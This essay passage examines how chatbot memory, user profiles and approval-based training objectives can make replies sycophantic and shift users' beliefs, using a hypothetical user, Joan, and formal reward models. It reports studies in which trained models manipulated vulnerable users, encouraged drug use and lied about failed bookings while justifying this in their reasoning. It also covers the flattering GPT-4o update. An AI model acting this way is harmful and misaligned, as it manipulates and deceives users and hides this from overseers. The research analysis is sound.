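With a rolling summary, a model writes a new summary after each conversation from the old one and the latest transcript. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a trial at Google DeepMind, with instructions that asked for detailed information about the user and a neutral account of the conversation. A summary of Joan's evening might record that she felt rejected when Beth didn't reply and said she pushes people away, or it might record only that she pushes people away. If the first summary leaves out the unanswered message, later ones can't restore it unless Joan mentions it again, because the model no longer sees the old transcript.

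An inferred user profile can go beyond anything the user said. The system might infer from several weeks of chats that the user fears closeness and tends to end friendships early. That inference could then affect replies about a job or a holiday, where the remarks behind it would never have come up.

A passing mood becomes a stored trait when a chatbot saves a user's remark without its date or cause. The current conversation preserves both, but retrieval from earlier conversations may lose them, and a summary or profile includes them only if the model wrote them in.

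### What users can see and delete

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes that users could ask the model to add to. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws on the chat history. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a redesign, this process is now the foundation of ChatGPT's memory. The process combines information from many chats and updates it as time passes, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went.

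Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, or delete it and turn memory off. They can also mark an item "Don't mention this again", but OpenAI says this only reduces future references and leaves the original source in place. ChatGPT may list sources below a personalised reply, though the list may not include everything that shaped the reply. Caswell (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the profile can include things the user never typed and that users can't see all of it.

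Gemini also has a memory summary that users can view and change, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini’s new Memory summary shows what it remembers about you*. Gemini can also use a person's web search history, and the Meta AI app can use their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

Deleting Joan's remark from ChatGPT takes several steps because it may be stored in more than one place. According to OpenAI guidance quoted in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and deleting the memory summary doesn't delete the chat. If Joan later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create a new memory from the chats that remain. To remove the remark fully, she has to delete every chat, archived chat, file and memory that contains it, and disconnect any app that might supply it again. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved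 memories for up to 30 days.

If Joan wants an opinion from a chatbot that knows nothing about her, an ordinary temporary chat may not be enough. AI Toolbox, which checked OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, reports that a temporary chat creates no memories but can still use existing ones. To keep the chatbot from using them, she has to choose "Unpersonalized" before her first message.

### Who writes the memories

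ChatGPT saves nearly all of its memories about users without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 people, 65 of whom had memories on file. The participants had obtained their ChatGPT records under European data protection law and donated them. Only 84 memories, or 4%, followed a message with a request such as "remember" or "add to memory". The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed some indirect requests, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

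About half of the ChatGPT memories (52%) were about the user's mind. Of these, 73% recorded a desire, 16% an intention, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief, with some memories in more than one category. Joan's remark would probably count as a belief, a category that includes views of oneself as well as other beliefs and values. Beliefs made up only about 6% of all memories, so stored self-judgements like hers may be fairly rare.

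The memories mostly matched what users had typed. GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history and judged that 77% stated or paraphrased something in it and another 14% followed logically from it. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, although some of those may have come from uploaded files it couldn't read. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

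Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories had direct grounding in users' text. This figure is less informative than it sounds because it measures the share of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories, and a long history contains most common words. The share was 47% when counting only words in the message that triggered the memory.

Both measures compare a memory with the transcript, not with the person. "Joan pushes people away" would score highly on either, because she said it. A faithful record can still mislead if the remark was untrue when she made it, or true only that evening. One real memory noted that a user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family. If the memory has no date, a model that reads it a year later can't tell whether the user is still lonely.

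Dash and colleagues studied only saved notes from before the redesign. They couldn't see which old passages ChatGPT retrieved, and their figures may not apply to the profile that the background process now builds.

### Does stored information make replies more agreeable?

Jain, Park and colleagues tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). At MIT and Penn State, they had 38 US students spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, all in one continuous conversation.

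The researchers then gave five models ten stories about everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The stories came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged that the writer was wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full two weeks of conversation, or with a short profile that a model had extracted from that conversation. GPT-4o classified a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't say or imply that the user had done anything wrong.

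| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's conversations (points) | Change with the stored profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Context raised agreement in four of the five models, and the profile had the largest effect in three of them. Adding a profile raised the share of cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault from about three in ten to about seven or eight in ten.

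Personal information can't be the only reason agreement rose. The researchers also filled the context with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the student. Agreement still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The models also didn't agree significantly more with students whose personality they had inferred more accurately.

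The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user, but their design can't separate the two effects. Giving a model the instruction with an empty profile would help settle the question. The difference matters to companies because rewording an instruction is much easier than redesigning a memory system.

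Knowing the user's politics did affect how models explained political topics. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views. Giving the models the students' conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it had inferred nothing. A chatbot can therefore agree with Joan without knowing her, but it needs to know her politics to explain political topics from her point of view.

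These models are no longer the newest, and the most recent of the five showed no significant effect of either kind of personal context. The researchers built their own profiles because they couldn't test the companies' memory systems directly. Some of the Llama result is also less reliable, because that model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations and the researchers had to exclude them. More importantly, they measured what the models wrote but not whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

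### Five days with and without memory

To measure the effect on users, Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots for daily 15-to-20-minute conversations about relationships. One chatbot had no personal information, one received a rolling summary of the earlier conversations, and one received a summary of a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand. The results cover the 992 people who completed all five days.

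In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more useful and competent. Closeness rose by 0.19 SD per session in the group without personal information. Memory did not significantly change that growth, and average closeness was almost identical with memory (4.18) and without it (4.16). Memory also did not significantly change self-efficacy, people's confidence in their own ability to cope. Participants noticed the personalisation, since they rated the memory chatbot as much more personalised than the one without memory (0.67 SD).

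*Tailored to you* summarises a similar, earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025). The chatbot's access to past chats had no effect on how appealing people found it or on their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool.

In exploratory tests from the five-day trial, the number of pieces of personal information in people's messages rose faster over the sessions with memory than without it. The average was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. People in the memory group didn't report sharing more, so they may not have noticed.

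At the end, participants also considered AI suggestions for new uses of a household object. Those who had talked to the memory chatbot accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (0.17 SD) but no more of the impossible ones. They may have trusted the chatbot more, though apparently not blindly. The researchers ran many such tests without correcting for their number, so one or two differences could easily be due to chance.

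Sumida and colleagues offer some support for the result on disclosure. They had 24 students hold ten short daily conversations with the voice agent. When a student felt more strongly that the agent remembered and understood them, they tended to feel more comfortable sharing personal matters in the next session. But students who already felt familiar with the agent also tended to think it had a better memory afterwards. The agent used the same memory system with every student, so the study can't show what would have happened without it.

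If memory does encourage disclosure, it creates its own feedback loop. The more Joan reveals, the more the system can store and the better the chatbot seems to remember her, which encourages her to reveal more.

The null results from the five-day trial don't rule out an effect of memory. The margin of error is wide enough that memory could have sped up the growth in closeness by about half, or slowed it slightly. Each day had a new topic, from the basics of a healthy relationship to planning a difficult conversation, so nobody spent the week discussing one quarrel. The researchers told the chatbots to use only what people had stated and not to guess at further traits. After the model escalated people's emotions in a pilot, they changed its instructions to prevent this. These precautions were sensible, but they removed much of what memory might have amplified.

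### Is memory what makes influence last?

AI conversations can have a lasting influence even when the chatbot has no memory, because users remember them. Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect part of the effect of a single AI conversation months later. A common worry is that memory turns a local bias, such as a slight lean towards the user in each reply, into a lasting change in the user. This is wrong if it means that influence can't last without memory. In the five-day trial, people became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice whether or not the chatbot had memory. Memory therefore can't explain that fall, but something other than AI might, because the trial had no group without AI.

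Memory isn't sufficient either, since a chatbot could remember everything Joan ever told it and still argue Beth's side. Giving GPT 5.1 a profile didn't make it significantly more agreeable, and several days of remembered conversations didn't measurably change people's confidence in themselves.

The most plausible version of the claim is that memory amplifies a bias that already exists. The retention formula suggests two ways this could happen. A fixed note such as "Beth can't keep a secret" adds to the push *b* whenever the system brings it up, whatever Joan now thinks. A summary that the system rewrites every evening from Joan's latest account follows her views, so it adds to the mirroring term *k*. With invented numbers and *b* = 0.01 SD:

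| | Final level at *r* = 0.9 (SD) | Final level at *r* = 0.97 (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Fixed note that adds 0.005 SD to each push | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Updated summary that adds 0.02 to *k* | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The note raises the final level by half in both columns. Like any other mirroring, the summary matters much more when Joan's opinions fade slowly.

A fixed note can also become outdated. If Joan stops using the chatbot for three weeks and retains 90% of her shift from each day to the next, only 11% of it is left when she returns, but the note is unchanged. A chatbot with memory might then respond as if she were still as angry as she was three weeks earlier, while one without memory would respond to how she writes now that she is calmer.

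But memory can carry helpful facts as easily as harmful ones. If Joan once mentioned that Beth drove her to hospital at two in the morning, a chatbot with memory could remind her. It could also point out that she has asked the same question eleven times. Without memory, it could do neither in a new conversation unless Joan brought up the facts herself. Whether memory strengthens or weakens a bias depends on what the system stores and how the model uses it.

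The evidence for amplification is suggestive but incomplete. Jain and colleagues found that a profile can make replies more sycophantic, but they did not measure users. Akbulut and colleagues did, but they did not deliberately make any chatbot sycophantic, and they recommend studying the two together.

Such a trial would need four groups: a neutral and a sycophantic chatbot, each with and without memory. Suppose memory makes no difference to the neutral chatbot's users, but trust in a friend falls by 7 points when the sycophantic chatbot has memory and by 4 points when it doesn't. Memory would then have amplified the effect of sycophancy by 3 points. The trial would need about 780 people per group, or about 3,100 in total, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an amplification of 0.2 SD. That is four times as many as a simple comparison of two chatbots would need.

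### Expiry dates, visible inferences and separate profiles

If the system deleted the fixed note after a month, Joan's final level in the table would fall back from 0.15 to 0.10 SD at *r* = 0.9, and half of the excess would be gone in a week. An expiry date would therefore help occasional users more than Joan, who might well say something similar the next evening and renew the note.

OpenAI's redesign partly addresses this problem by updating old information. That works well for a trip to Singapore, which ends on a known day, but "pushes people away" has no end date. OpenAI's announcement reports tests of whether ChatGPT remembers facts, follows preferences and takes account of time, but none of whether its memory makes it more agreeable. A simpler safeguard might be to store the remark with its date and cause, so that the record would show a later model that Joan said it one evening about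 one unanswered message.

Showing users what the system has inferred lets them correct mistakes. Jain and colleagues propose keeping the profile visible at the top of the screen and marking which details influenced each reply, but they didn't test this. ChatGPT and Gemini already show a summary, but Joan has to open it, recognise the problem and change it. If she reads "pushes people away" on another bad evening, she may agree with it, and seeing it in writing might make it more convincing. The warning labels that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested also give reason for doubt, because they made people trust the chatbot less without clearly reducing its influence.

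The evidence is somewhat better for separate profiles, which would keep what Joan says about friends out of her conversations about work. In the MIT and Penn State study, a profile drawn from students' own chats made three models much more agreeable about ten conflicts that had nothing to do with those chats. Keeping irrelevant details out should prevent some of this. It wouldn't help if the instruction to personalise is the real cause, and it wouldn't protect Joan when she asks about Beth, because the note is in her friendships profile.

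Users can also avoid creating a memory. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword messages so that they no longer describe the sender. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied sensitive information to the user, and they kept roughly the same meaning. Rewording suits factual questions best. If Joan asked only how people in general can tell whether they push others away, the chatbot would have little to store about her, but also less information to use in its answer.

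Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by comparing its reply with the one it would give without any context. Joan can make a similar comparison by asking the same question in her usual chat and in an unpersonalised temporary one. She would need to repeat the question a few times, because replies vary by chance. If only the replies in her usual chat keep describing Beth as the latest in a long line of disappointing friends, that idea probably came from memory.

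## How training objectives give influence a direction

If memory amplifies a lean that a chatbot's replies already have, training is a likely source of that lean. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise a score, called the training objective. For ChatGPT, this score combines several reward signals, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it.

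If replies that take the user's side score slightly higher on these signals on average, training makes such replies more common for everyone who brings a quarrel to the chatbot, even though none of the signals is about Joan's friendship with Beth.

### Approval, satisfaction and return visits

A company could ask Joan to rate each reply, ask how satisfied she is at the end of the evening, or count how often she comes back over six weeks. These scores reward different things:

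| Score | What tends to raise it | Change in Joan that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one reply | Sympathy, agreement, a confident tone | She stops doubting the reply before she rates it |
| Satisfaction with a conversation | Early replies that lead to a pleasant ending | She becomes easier to please within the half hour |
| Return visits over six weeks | Lasting usefulness, but also habit and dependence | She has fewer other people to ask |

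A chatbot can raise its score by changing the user, whether the score comes from a thumbs-up on one reply, a rating of the whole conversation or a count of return visits. When the score covers a longer period, the change has more time to affect it. Suppose Joan is talking to a chatbot about a quarrel with Beth. If she clicks the thumbs-up a few seconds after reading a reply, only what happens to her in those seconds can count. If the score covers the whole conversation, the chatbot could raise it by encouraging her to send Beth an angry message early on and then praising her courage. If the score counts return visits, helping her make up with Beth on the first evening might lead to one visit, while keeping the quarrel alive might lead to 42.

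Scores that cover a longer period can also reflect harm that shorter-term scores miss. If Joan sends the message on Monday and regrets it on Thursday, her thumbs-up from Monday doesn't change, but she may stop using the app, which would lower the longer-term score.

### Scoring by a person who can change

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning has a world in some state, actions that change the state, and a fixed rule for scoring what happens. When the score is meant to reflect a person's preferences, the fixed rule implies that nothing the AI does can alter them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model has five parts:

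- *s*, the state of the outside world
- θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgements
- *a*, the AI's action
- a transition rule, which gives the chance of each next *s* and θ after each action
- a scoring rule for every possible θ

A person may rate the same reply differently after the AI has changed them, so someone has to decide whether to use the person's ratings from before or after the change.

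A two-evening example shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose Joan is either undecided about Beth or convinced that Beth can't be trusted. Each evening, the chatbot gives her either a balanced reply or one that sides with her. A balanced reply leaves her undecided the next evening, and a siding reply leaves her convinced. Her ratings out of 10, with invented numbers, are:

| | Balanced reply | Siding reply |
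|---|---|---|
| Joan when undecided | 6 | 4 |
| Joan when convinced | 2 | 9 |

She starts undecided, and would have stayed undecided without the chatbot. Write *R*(θ, *a*) for her rating of reply *a* in cognitive state θ, with θ₁ and θ₂ for her state on the two evenings and θ₃ for her state afterwards. Three of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are then:

- present preferences: *R*(θ₁, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₂, *a*₂)
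- initial preferences: *R*(θ₁, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₁, *a*₂)
- final preferences: *R*(θ₃, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₃, *a*₂)

| Replies on the two evenings | Present | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, balanced | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Balanced, siding | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Siding, balanced | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Siding, siding | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

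Siding twice scores highest when each reply is judged by Joan's preferences at the time. It loses two points on the first evening but gains three on the second, because Joan has changed by then. Its lead is even larger when both replies are judged by her final preferences, because once convinced, she approves of the first reply, which she disliked when she read it.

Influence lowers the score once, then raises it every evening afterwards. Over Joan's six weeks, always siding would total 373 points by present preferences, compared with 252 for always staying balanced. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, influence is the best policy over a long enough horizon (the time the score covers). In their own example,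 an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's first exposure loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third.

Carroll and colleagues think that training recommender systems to maximize clicks roughly amounts to scoring them by users' present preferences, because users click according to their preferences at the time. They liken the standard training of chatbots on human choices to scoring by final preferences, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. Both comparisons are approximate. In this theory, an incentive also describes only the highest-scoring behavior, which real training may never find.

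The mathematics also doesn't determine whether a change is bad. If Beth really had been passing on Joan's secrets for years, all the numbers could stay the same, but the replies that side with the user would look like help. Carroll and colleagues make this point by retelling the story of Bob so that the influence seems desirable.

### Why initial preferences don't solve the problem

Scoring by Joan's initial preferences seems like an obvious fix. In the table, it favors two balanced replies, and because the chatbot can't change how she felt on the first evening, it would seem that changing her could not raise the score.

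But suppose the company learns Joan's preferences on a bad evening, when she is already convinced. Siding with her twice now scores 18, and staying balanced twice scores 4. If Beth apologises the next morning and Joan becomes undecided again, a siding reply still scores 9 and a balanced one 2, because the ratings from the bad evening still apply. The highest-scoring chatbot would side with her until she was convinced again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot trained on what a user called Charlie wanted at the start, including some unhealthy habits of thought that he might later have questioned. Asking for new ratings every month wouldn't necessarily help, since Joan would still prefer siding replies if she was convinced when asked.

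Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences can also reward it for changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that maximises his initial preferences would encourage him until he became one. He would come to hate being a poet, but the AI would score best by keeping him at it.

The paper considers five other objectives, and each has its own cost:

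- One uses the preferences Joan would have developed without the AI. It allows her to change her mind by herself, but gives no credit for helping her to a better view than she would have reached alone.
- Another forbids any change in her preferences compared with having no AI. That would rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapy chatbot.
- A third picks one set of preferences as the right one, such as those Joan would have if she knew all the facts. Somebody then has to choose it.
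- The most cautious accepts only behavior that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as having no AI. If a permanently balanced chatbot stands in for "no AI" in the example, even one siding reply fails this test, because it lowers the undecided Joan's total from 12 to 10.
- The last scores each reply separately.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and assume that everyone's preferences are known. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often one would fail with real users.

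### Is it safe to train on single replies?

A company that scores each reply separately might expect its training not to produce long-term influence. Training rewards a chatbot for changing a user over several weeks only if the score covers those weeks, and a single-reply score doesn't include the reply's effect on the user's later ratings.

With the ratings above, scoring each evening separately favors the balanced reply. On the first evening, the balanced reply is rated 6 and the siding reply 4. Joan stays undecided, and the balanced reply is rated higher again on the second evening. Scoring both evenings together would have favored siding. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive for one kind of plan, in which the chatbot accepts a worse rating today to make Joan easier to please tomorrow.

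If the undecided Joan enjoys sympathy slightly more than balance and gives the siding reply 7 instead of 4, that reply beats the balanced one by 7 to 6 on the first evening, which leaves her convinced. It wins by 9 to 2 on the second. Joan ends up exactly where a chatbot trained to plan ahead would have taken her, even though each score covered only one reply.

Single-reply training doesn't reward planning to change the user, but it doesn't follow that the user won't change. In the retention formula, the final level depends on the size of the push *b*, whatever its cause. A mild preference for sympathy among the people who rated replies can therefore move Joan as far as a long-term strategy that produces the same push.

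A short horizon can also hide later harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that scores only the next click will keep recommending clickbait, but it can learn to stop if later visits also count. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence possible and gives them time to raise the score, so no length is safe for every kind of influence.

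It may also be hard to confine training to single replies. If a company retrains its model every few months on users' ratings, earlier versions will already have influenced some of the raters. Many of them may have changed as Joan did, so that they give a 9 to replies that side with them.

### Training on users' thumbs-up

Models can learn to exploit users from conversations of only one or two turns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and violence in therapy-style chats with users who wanted encouragement. It also told users that failed flight bookings had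 gone through, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Even when just 2% were, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of missing these users entirely. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the change. The result makes user profiles more worrying, because such a model could learn to use cues like a stored note that Joan relies heavily on the chatbot's opinion.

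Two remedies worked only partly. Making ordinary safety training up to three quarters of the data barely reduced harmful replies in therapy chats, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking. Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check, because the model nearly always justified the harmful advice there as good for the user.

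Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result doesn't show that long horizons are harmless. Since harm also occurred with one or two steps, short horizons aren't sufficient for safety.

The main weakness is that the users were language models whose instructions led them to reward bad behavior. The experiments therefore show how such ratings affect a model in training, but not how many real people would give them. The researchers reply that a small minority of such users is enough, which their 2% result supports. They found similar behavior in larger models, though none had more than 27 billion parameters, and all are now old. The harms were also far cruder than anything in Joan's conversations. An outside reader could easily see that a therapist shouldn't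 encourage drug use, but would find it harder to judge how much sympathy for Joan is too much.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The problem was clear within two days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

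According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and the company released it.

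The trial added a second stage of selection by approval after training. OpenAI says that such trials track ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Even if a company trains only on single replies and never rewards return visits, choosing the version that people use more often over time favors whatever brings them back.

This episode is the best real-world evidence that changing the training objective can shift a chatbot's replies to a whole population in one direction. It doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, since OpenAI changed several things at once, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also described only the replies, not their effect on users' beliefs, and the episode lasted only days.

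OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". One of its remedies was to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if users tire of flattery and come to regret it, as they do with clickbait, but may not if they get used to it. Long-term satisfaction is a score with a long horizon, and such a score can favor sycophancy even when immediate ratings don't. In the two-evening example, the undecided Joan prefers balanced replies each time she rates one, but siding with her produces more total satisfaction over both evenings.

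### What users reward

Naveed and Fain's experiments suggest that a company would favor different versions of a model depending on which score it used. Of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, the objective one was the most accurate under pressure but the least popular. Its users gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26.

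A company that trained on these ratings would move its model away from the objective version. But it would have little reason to make the model more agreeable than the unmodified version, because people didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher. Ratings may stop rewarding agreement once a model is fairly agreeable, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a slight preference for more.

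Conversation length would have given the company no reason to prefer any version. People had 3.6 exchanges per topic with the objective version and 3.4 with the unmodified one, a difference well within chance. In a second experiment, Naveed and Fain had 198 people improve two emails with feedback from one of the same four versions. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions either. Of these measures, only approval clearly counted against the objective assistant.

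People may have disliked the objective assistant's manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both at once. If so, a company could train a model to disagree more warmly without making it less accurate. If people dislike the disagreement itself, training on any score based on approval will keep pushing the model towards agreement. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell which explanation was right, and the conversations in their study were too short to show whether users would come to value an objective assistant over several weeks.

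### What developers aim for and what they score

OpenAI's stated aims mostly oppose the bias toward pleasing users that approval-based training rewards. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) reorganises the Model Spec, the company's description of how it wants its models to behave, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't assume they want it to just because they seem likely to enjoy hearing that perspective. So unless Joan asks the chatbot to take her side, it should look at the quarrel objectively.

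The same update tells models to use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. A model with a long record of Joan's chats therefore has to learn what she wants without concluding that she wants agreement.

The new text also addresses whether a model should be judged by Joan's immediate reaction or by what she would think on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a long passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what somebody really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked facts or more time to think. If Joan is about to send an angry email, for instance, the model can say she might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as her decision.

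In Carroll and colleagues' terms, OpenAI gives some weight to the preferences Joan would have on reflection but doesn't let the model act on its guess about them. This compromise is sensible, but it leaves the hard cases to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Joan's case is difficult because no single reply is clearly wrong.

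Anthropic has a comparable document, Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as based on rules and principles of action, and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue. With Joan, one model might follow a rule against flattery, while the other might try to be the sort of friend who wouldn't flatter her. Either could still flatter her if the training score favors flattery.

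Much less is public about the scores themselves. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI commits to optimising replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out return visits as a goal in their own right, but somebody at OpenAI still has to judge which visits are beneficial. OpenAI also calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", says it isn't a complete account of training, and concedes that training can accidentally teach a model behaviour that contradicts the Spec.

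The GPT-4o update is a clear example, because the Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. In its explanation, OpenAI named the kinds of reward signal it uses but not how much weight each one gets. The description would fit a model for which users' ratings made up 2% of the score as well as one for which they made up 40%, though the two might treat Joan very differently.

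OpenAI now also publishes tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and reports broad improvement over time. The tests use only a few examples for each principle, so they are better at detecting a reply that breaks a rule than a slight bias across thousands of acceptable replies.

Anthropic says that in one part of Claude's training, it had another copy of Claude grade replies to invented relationship scenarios and removed the user's approval from that part of the score. But the grader is also a language model and may share some of the bias it is supposed to correct, and Anthropic's description doesn't cover the rest of Claude's training.

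### A score for both sides of a quarrel

Companies could penalise some kinds of bias in training without following users for weeks. For example, one of Naveed and Fain's tests used 1,591 pairs of stories, each describing the same conflict from opposite sides. The unmodified GPT-5.4-mini told both narrators that they weren't in the wrong in 24.6% of the pairs. The figure was 62.7% for the strongly sycophantic version and 19.4% for the objective one.

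A company could turn this test into a training signal by lowering the score whenever a model sides with both Joan and Beth. This signal would need only single replies, so it wouldn't reward a model for planning to change anyone. It also wouldn't depend on whether Joan was undecided or convinced when she rated the reply.

It would miss any bias that doesn't flatter the person telling the story. A model that tended to advise people to end difficult friendships might advise both Joan and Beth to end theirs, while saying that each was partly at fault. To detect this bias, the company would have to compare its users' friendships with those of similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

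## Changes in how users understand themselves

A company can check a chatbot's advice about a quarrel by telling the chatbot the story from both sides. By the end of her six weeks, Joan believes that she trusts people too easily. The company can't check that belief the same way, because only Joan has told the chatbot anything about her.

That might make such a belief unusually easy to change. But Joan also knows far more about herself than about most subjects on which a chatbot could persuade her.

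### Why self-understanding might be easy to move

Someone who discusses universal basic income with a chatbot can check the figures it gives or ask a colleague who disagrees. When Joan discusses herself, she supplies the evidence, and she chooses it on evenings when she feels let down. If she describes four friends who disappointed her and leaves out the twenty who didn't, even an impartial reply will be based on those four. Philosopher Muriel Leuenberger (2026) points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that an AI companion, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, can't watch what its user does or talk to anyone else about them. It is therefore badly placed to correct self-deception.

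Other people seldom get the chance to correct a new view of ourselves either, because few of us mention it. Joan's sister may hear a lot about Beth without hearing that Joan now thinks of herself as gullible. Even if she did, whether Joan trusts people too easily may be harder to settle than whether Beth told a colleague about the job search, because it depends on how much trust is too much.

Accepting a description can also change the behavior it describes. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect. People who learn that they belong to some category may think and act differently as a result, and the category then has to fit people who have changed. Rocks don't do this, whatever geologists call them. Hacking mainly had in mind categories that experts apply to many people, such as psychiatric diagnoses, but a similar loop could form around one person. In the third week, Joan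 typed that she always pushes people away. Suppose the chatbot keeps treating this as a fact about her:

1. Joan comes to believe it, and expects new friendships to fail.
2. She turns down a colleague's invitation to lunch.
3. The colleague stops inviting her.
4. Joan takes the silence as proof and tells the chatbot about it.

The remark was false when Joan typed it and has since become truer. A belief about basic income can't become truer in this way, because thinking that the policy would fail doesn't make it fail. The loop raises *r* in the retention formula because Joan's life now reminds her of the belief between conversations, and would still do so if she deleted the app.

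Believing a description of oneself can also make it less accurate. If Joan believes that she trusts people too easily, she will probably become more guarded, and in a few months the description may no longer fit her.

In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) describes something close to a loop in recommendation algorithms. If a user watches some pottery videos, TikTok shows them more, and a passing interest may become part of who the user thinks they are. Osler calls this "narrative railroading". Her example and Joan's show how a loop could work, but they aren't evidence that chatbots often start one.

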